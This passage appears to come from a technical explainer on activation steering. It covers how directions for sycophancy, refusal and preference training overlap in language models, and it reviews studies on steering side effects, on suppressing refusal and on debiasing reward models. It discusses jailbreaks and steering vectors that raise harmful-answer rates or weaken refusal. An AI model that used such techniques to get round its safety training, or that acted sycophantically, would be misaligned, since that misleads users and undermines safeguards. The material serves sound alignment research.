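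### Three readings of the shared part

Suppose the first coordinate in the example tracks an apologetic tone. Refusals often start with "I'm sorry", and so do responses that give in to a user who pushes back. There are at least three ways to explain why all three directions include this coordinate.

The correlation between sycophancy and refusal could reflect a common cause. The model might detect that the user is likely to be displeased, and this signal might make the model more likely both to give in to the user and to decline a risky request. Preference training that strengthened the signal would then change both behaviours.

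The correlation could come from a confound in the contrast data. The sycophantic examples and the refusals may have happened to be more apologetic than the examples they were compared with, and raters may have preferred apologetic responses. In that case, changing the tone would not affect how often the model agrees with false claims or refuses requests.

The shared part could also belong to the behaviours themselves. If a grovelling apology is part of what makes a response sycophantic, projecting it out of the sycophancy direction removes some of the sycophancy rather than a confound.

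The three vectors are the same under every reading, so calculations on them can't show which reading is right, but experiments can help. If the overlap disappears when researchers rewrite the examples to match in tone and length, it was probably a confound. If it remains, they can steer along only the shared part and see whether either behaviour changes. Distinguishing a cause of sycophancy from a part of it is harder, because the answer depends on how sycophancy is defined.

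### Why the order of removal matters

Researchers often want to remove several directions. Suppose we want to know what is left of the RLHF direction in the example without sycophancy and refusal. Projecting out *s* and then *r* gives a different answer from projecting out *r* and then *s*:

| Order | What remains of *g* | Projection onto *s* | Projection onto *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, then refusal | (0.48, −0.43, −0.36) | −0.135 | 0 |
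| Refusal, then sycophancy | (0.48, −0.28, −0.48) | 0 | −0.096 |

In both cases, the second step partly undoes the first. Because *r* contains some of *s*, subtracting a multiple of *r* reintroduces a sycophancy component with the opposite sign.

The usual fix is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which projects the first direction out of the second before removing both. This removes the entire plane containing *s* and *r*, so the remainder is the same in either order. But the order affects how much of the RLHF direction each behaviour seems to account for. Together, sycophancy and refusal account for 47% of its squared length. If sycophancy is removed first, 25% goes to sycophancy and 22% to refusal. If refusal is removed first, 36% goes to refusal and 11% to sycophancy. A claim that sycophancy "makes up 25% of the RLHF direction" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of order, unless the behaviour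 directions are perpendicular.

### Does overlap predict side effects?

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether the cosine between two behaviour directions predicts how steering a model along one direction affects the other behaviour. It used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs.

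For each behaviour, Raj computed a difference-of-means direction from questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Let *B_j* be the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing behaviour *j*. The causal transfer from behaviour *i* to behaviour *j* is

$$T_{i\to j}=B_j(\text{steered along } v_i)-B_j(\text{unsteered})$$

Each push was 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. Testing 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. Raj compared these with the cosines using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the pairs fall in the same order on both measures and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

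The correlation averaged 0.290 over the 28 combinations of model and depth, and was positive in every model, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372. Raj recalculated it for all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels, and no other assignment gave as high a correlation as the real one (*p* = 0.000198). The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it is weak. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero.

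It may seem odd that the signs can carry information when the sizes don't. Consider four invented pairs of behaviours:

| Cosine | Causal transfer |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.01 |
| −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 |

The overlaps and effects always have the same sign, and their signed correlation is 0.6, but the larger overlaps have the smaller effects. In Raj's data, even the sign of an overlap doesn't reliably predict the sign of the effect. So a cosine of 0.5 between an RLHF direction and a sycophancy direction would be only weak evidence that steering along one will increase the other, and it wouldn't show by how much.

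Cosines look much less predictive here than in the earlier result from Li and colleagues, where overlap with refusal explained most of the variation in harmful answers. Li and colleagues looked at one affected behaviour, whereas Raj included every pair and pooled results from depths where steering did very little. The average size of the transfer was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the models, and only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. When effects are this small, noise will scramble their ranking, so the pooled figure may understate the relationship at the depth where transfer was largest.

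### Controls, depth and open-ended responses

Raj also checked whether each direction affected its own behaviour for the right reason. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer and looked for the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 settings. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the relevant answer an average of 12.4 points in the intended direction.

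Raj then replaced each direction with three kinds of control, using 20 of each kind per setting. The first was a random direction of the same length. The second was computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled. The third was a random direction scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the original direction did. The average effect of each kind was below half a percentage point.

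| Control | Settings where the real direction beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | 92 of 109 |

Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where the real direction passed in only 17 of 32 settings. They were also harder to beat than random directions in the cosine comparisons. Each setting had only 20 controls, so the percentiles are rough. Raj ran these controls only for each direction's effect on its own behaviour, so they don't show how much of the transfer between behaviours is specific to the real directions.

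The best layers were 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen. Comparing all four models at 42% depth could therefore make Qwen's behaviours look less entangled than they are.

Settings can stay within the benchmark limits and still damage an ability that those benchmarks don't measure. Settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered scores on GSM8K, which Raj had not used for selection, by 10.2 points on average. However, the test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

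Raj then had the models write full responses to 24 prompts per behaviour. A judge model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering either way increased hallucination. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of responses because some steered responses in Llama 3.1 never ended. The transfer results come entirely from multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for ordinary writing.

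Even the sycophancy direction depended on the questions used to build it. Raj built one version from questions about language research and another from questions about politics, then tested each on the other topic. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically significant in only 9.

### A large overlap with a small side effect

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, give a concrete case of geometry overstating a side effect. They extracted persona vectors for ten personality traits, using the method of Chen and colleagues, and found a cosine of 0.601 between "nervous" and "careless". They then steered a model along the nervous vector and had a judge score both traits from 0 to 100:

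| Strength | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% as large as the main one.

If the two vectors are about equally long, a push of strength 2 along the nervous vector also moves the activation about 1.2 units along the careless vector. A push of one unit along the careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points. Evidently, either the shared component raises carelessness much less than the rest of the careless vector does, or some other part of the nervous vector counteracts it.

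Nervousness and carelessness even had opposite effects on a third behaviour, giving harmful answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering towards carelessness raised the rate of harmful answers from 25.3% to 29.1%, while steering towards nervousness lowered it to 21.1%. These changes are modest, but they show that one direction can overlap with another without sharing all its effects.

Feng and colleagues attribute the correlations to stereotypes in the training text. The cosine was 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", for example, and 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless". The correlations could also come from a shared style in the responses used to extract the vectors, since nervous and careless writing may both be disorganised.

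In one test, the side effects of combining two vectors were predictable. The "inventive" vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the "nervous" vector alone raised it by 7.7, and adding both raised it by 8.4, the sum of the two. In another test, Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector fixed and varied the "compassionate" vector, which changed agreeableness about nine times as much as extraversion. They treat this as evidence of causal independence, but the test covers only one pair of traits.

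### Steering with fewer side effects

One response to correlated directions is to choose a push that disturbs other features as little as possible. *Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering**, propose a method called COAST for this. Let *h* be the original activation, *d* the target direction and *x* the steered activation, with all three scaled to length one. COAST looks for the *x* that minimises

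$$(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\cdot x=\alpha$$

The number α sets how closely the new activation must align with the target. Σ is the average of *aa*ᵀ over activations *a* from ordinary text, so the penalty is high when the change lies along directions in which those activations tend to be large.

This example ignores the requirement to keep the length fixed. Suppose two coordinates each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8. We want to move one unit along the first while keeping the step's average squared dot product with the coordinates small. For the step (1, 0), that average is 1. The step (1, −0.8) also moves one unit along the first coordinate, but its average is only 0.36, because the coordinates tend to rise together and the second term partly cancels the first.

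COAST's main results compare it with three other steering methods for suppressing refusal in four chat models. At the same success rate, its accuracy on general benchmarks was up to 20% higher than with plain vector addition. But its advantage over Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, was tiny. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate differed from Slerp's by −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points, and its accuracy by −0.3 to +0.3. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and little from accounting for correlated features.

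This may be because avoiding heavily used directions can mean avoiding those that later layers respond to most. Without the length constraint, the optimal change is proportional to Σ⁻¹*d*, which resembles the formula for the probes that Sadeghi and Becker found to be worse for steering than differences of means.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their cost measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with benchmark accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B. However, each data point used a different steering strength, and stronger steering raises the measure and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of steering strength would correlate strongly with accuracy here. The method protects whatever is common in the reference text, which may not include sycophancy. Researchers can give particular features extra weight in the formula, but the experiments don't test whether this would protect a chosen behaviour.

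### Separating a vector's effect from its safety cost

A more targeted approach is to learn which part of a steering vector causes the unwanted effect. Removing the usual refusal direction from the vector leaves most of the harm to safety in place. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) therefore search for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, learns a direction, projects it out of the steering vector and rescales the result to the original length. The training objective rewards refusal of harmful requests, with two constraints. The new vector must produce nearly the same responses as the old one on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

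They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, six of which involved jailbreaks. These are the average rates of harmful answers:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

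The method also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that weren't in its training data. The new vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original vectors' effect on the target behaviour in the three models. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals were up to about four points higher than with the original vectors.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety comes from a separable component of the vector. The results clearly show that a different vector can have almost the same intended effect without that harm. It is less clear that the original vector *v* contained a distinct harmful component, because removing one freely chosen direction can change a vector in many ways. For any direction *u* at an acute angle to *v*, removing the part of *v* perpendicular to *u* leaves a multiple of *u*. After rescaling, CAST can therefore reach any vector of the same length within 90° of the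 original. Both Qwen models also ended up safer than without steering, so the new vectors must increase refusal rather than leave it unchanged.

Much of the result depended on the constraints. For corrigibility in Llama, training without them lowered the behaviour score by 4.15 points on a 10-point scale and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 50 percentage points. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the rest.

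The learned directions had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another, so they shared some structure, but there was no universal safety direction. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions from Qwen 7B and removed this average from a sycophancy vector they hadn't used in training. The original sycophancy vector raised the rate of harmful answers by 10.6 points, and removing the average direction reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Running CAST on the sycophancy vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

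This result is weaker evidence than it seems that sycophancy can be separated from refusal, because the original vector had raised the sycophancy score by only 0.047 out of 10, so there was almost no intended effect to preserve. The vector was labelled "sycophancy", but it changed safety far more than it changed measured sycophancy, which is a good reason not to interpret a direction by its label alone.

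### Removing biases from reward models

The reward vector *w* at the end of a reward model is one version of the RLHF direction, and researchers have tried removing unwanted components from it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, computed difference-of-means directions for several biases in five public reward models, then projected them out of the last activation before the score. When the score is a simple product, this is the same as projecting the bias direction *p* out of *w*:

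$$w\cdot\left[h-(p\cdot h)\,p\right]=\left[w-(w\cdot p)\,p\right]\cdot h$$

The method worked well for length. A Llama 3.1 8B reward model from the research institute Ai2 preferred a short correct solution to a wrong one 81% of the time, but a long correct solution only 56% of the time. Removing the length direction raised the rate for long solutions to 76% and left the rate for short ones almost unchanged. The method also worked for uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models, and removing the uncertainty direction nearly eliminated this drop. The results were mixed for bias towards answers in a particular position, with clear improvements in only some models and datasets.

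Sycophancy was different. Fein and colleagues built the sycophancy direction by comparing responses that agreed with a user's suggested answer to ones that disagreed. The table shows some results before and after they removed this direction. The third column covers questions that the reward model gets right on its own, and the fourth covers questions it gets wrong.

| Reward model | Questions | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
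|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 Llama 8B | General knowledge | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | Maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | Mixed reasoning | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | General knowledge | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |

Removing the direction often reduced agreement with mistaken users, but it usually reduced agreement with correct users even more. In terms of the earlier example, the shared part also carried useful information, since a user's suggestion is sometimes right, so it couldn't be discarded as a confound.

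A second test supports the same conclusion. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of example for each bias, removed the direction it found, then trained another. For length in the Ai2 model, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, which suggests that one direction held almost all the information. For sycophancy, even the first classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77 when separating agreement with users who were wrong from agreement with users who were right. Most of these models had no good linear direction specific to agreement with users who were wrong.

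They also class a preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant to this method, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the same test, AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.85 fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one removal, which is not obviously a worse result than for length.

The effect of removing a direction can also depend on how much of it is removed. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence in the Skywork Qwen 8B model, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Ai2 model, removing half of each component raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing each component entirely lowered it to 0.10. The directions contained both a bias towards confident answers and information about which answers were right.

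Removing several biases together barely changed average ranking accuracy on a general benchmark, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. But accuracy only measures which response scores higher, not by how much. In one Skywork model, the average score gap between good and bad responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.0. In RLHF, smaller gaps give the reward less influence relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Someone using the corrected reward model may need to lower β, the weight on that penalty, to get the same amount of training. Without that adjustment, a fall in bias could partly reflect weaker training.

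### Tests for a claim about one axis

Suppose someone claims that preference training makes a model more sycophantic by moving it along a particular direction. The claim should survive the following tests:

1. The overlap between the RLHF and sycophancy directions exceeds a shuffled-label baseline, and remains when the contrast examples match in length, tone and topic.
2. It also remains after removing refusal and other plausible rivals as a group. If the researchers divide the overlap between behaviours, they show how the shares change with the order.
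3. Steering along the direction changes sycophancy more than shuffled-label directions and equally disruptive random ones do, at a layer that works for that model family. The effect appears in open-ended responses as well as multiple-choice answers.
4. Steering along the shared part alone changes sycophancy. If only the remainder does, the overlap isn't what connects the RLHF direction to the behaviour.
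5. The researchers measure refusal, agreement with users who are right, and general abilities alongside sycophancy. A direction that changes all of them equally may be real, but "sycophancy" is the wrong name for it.
6. Checkpoints from just before and after preference training differ along the direction, and preventing that movement during training reduces the rise in sycophancy. Steering a finished model can't establish this, because a direction can control a behaviour without being the route by which training changed it.
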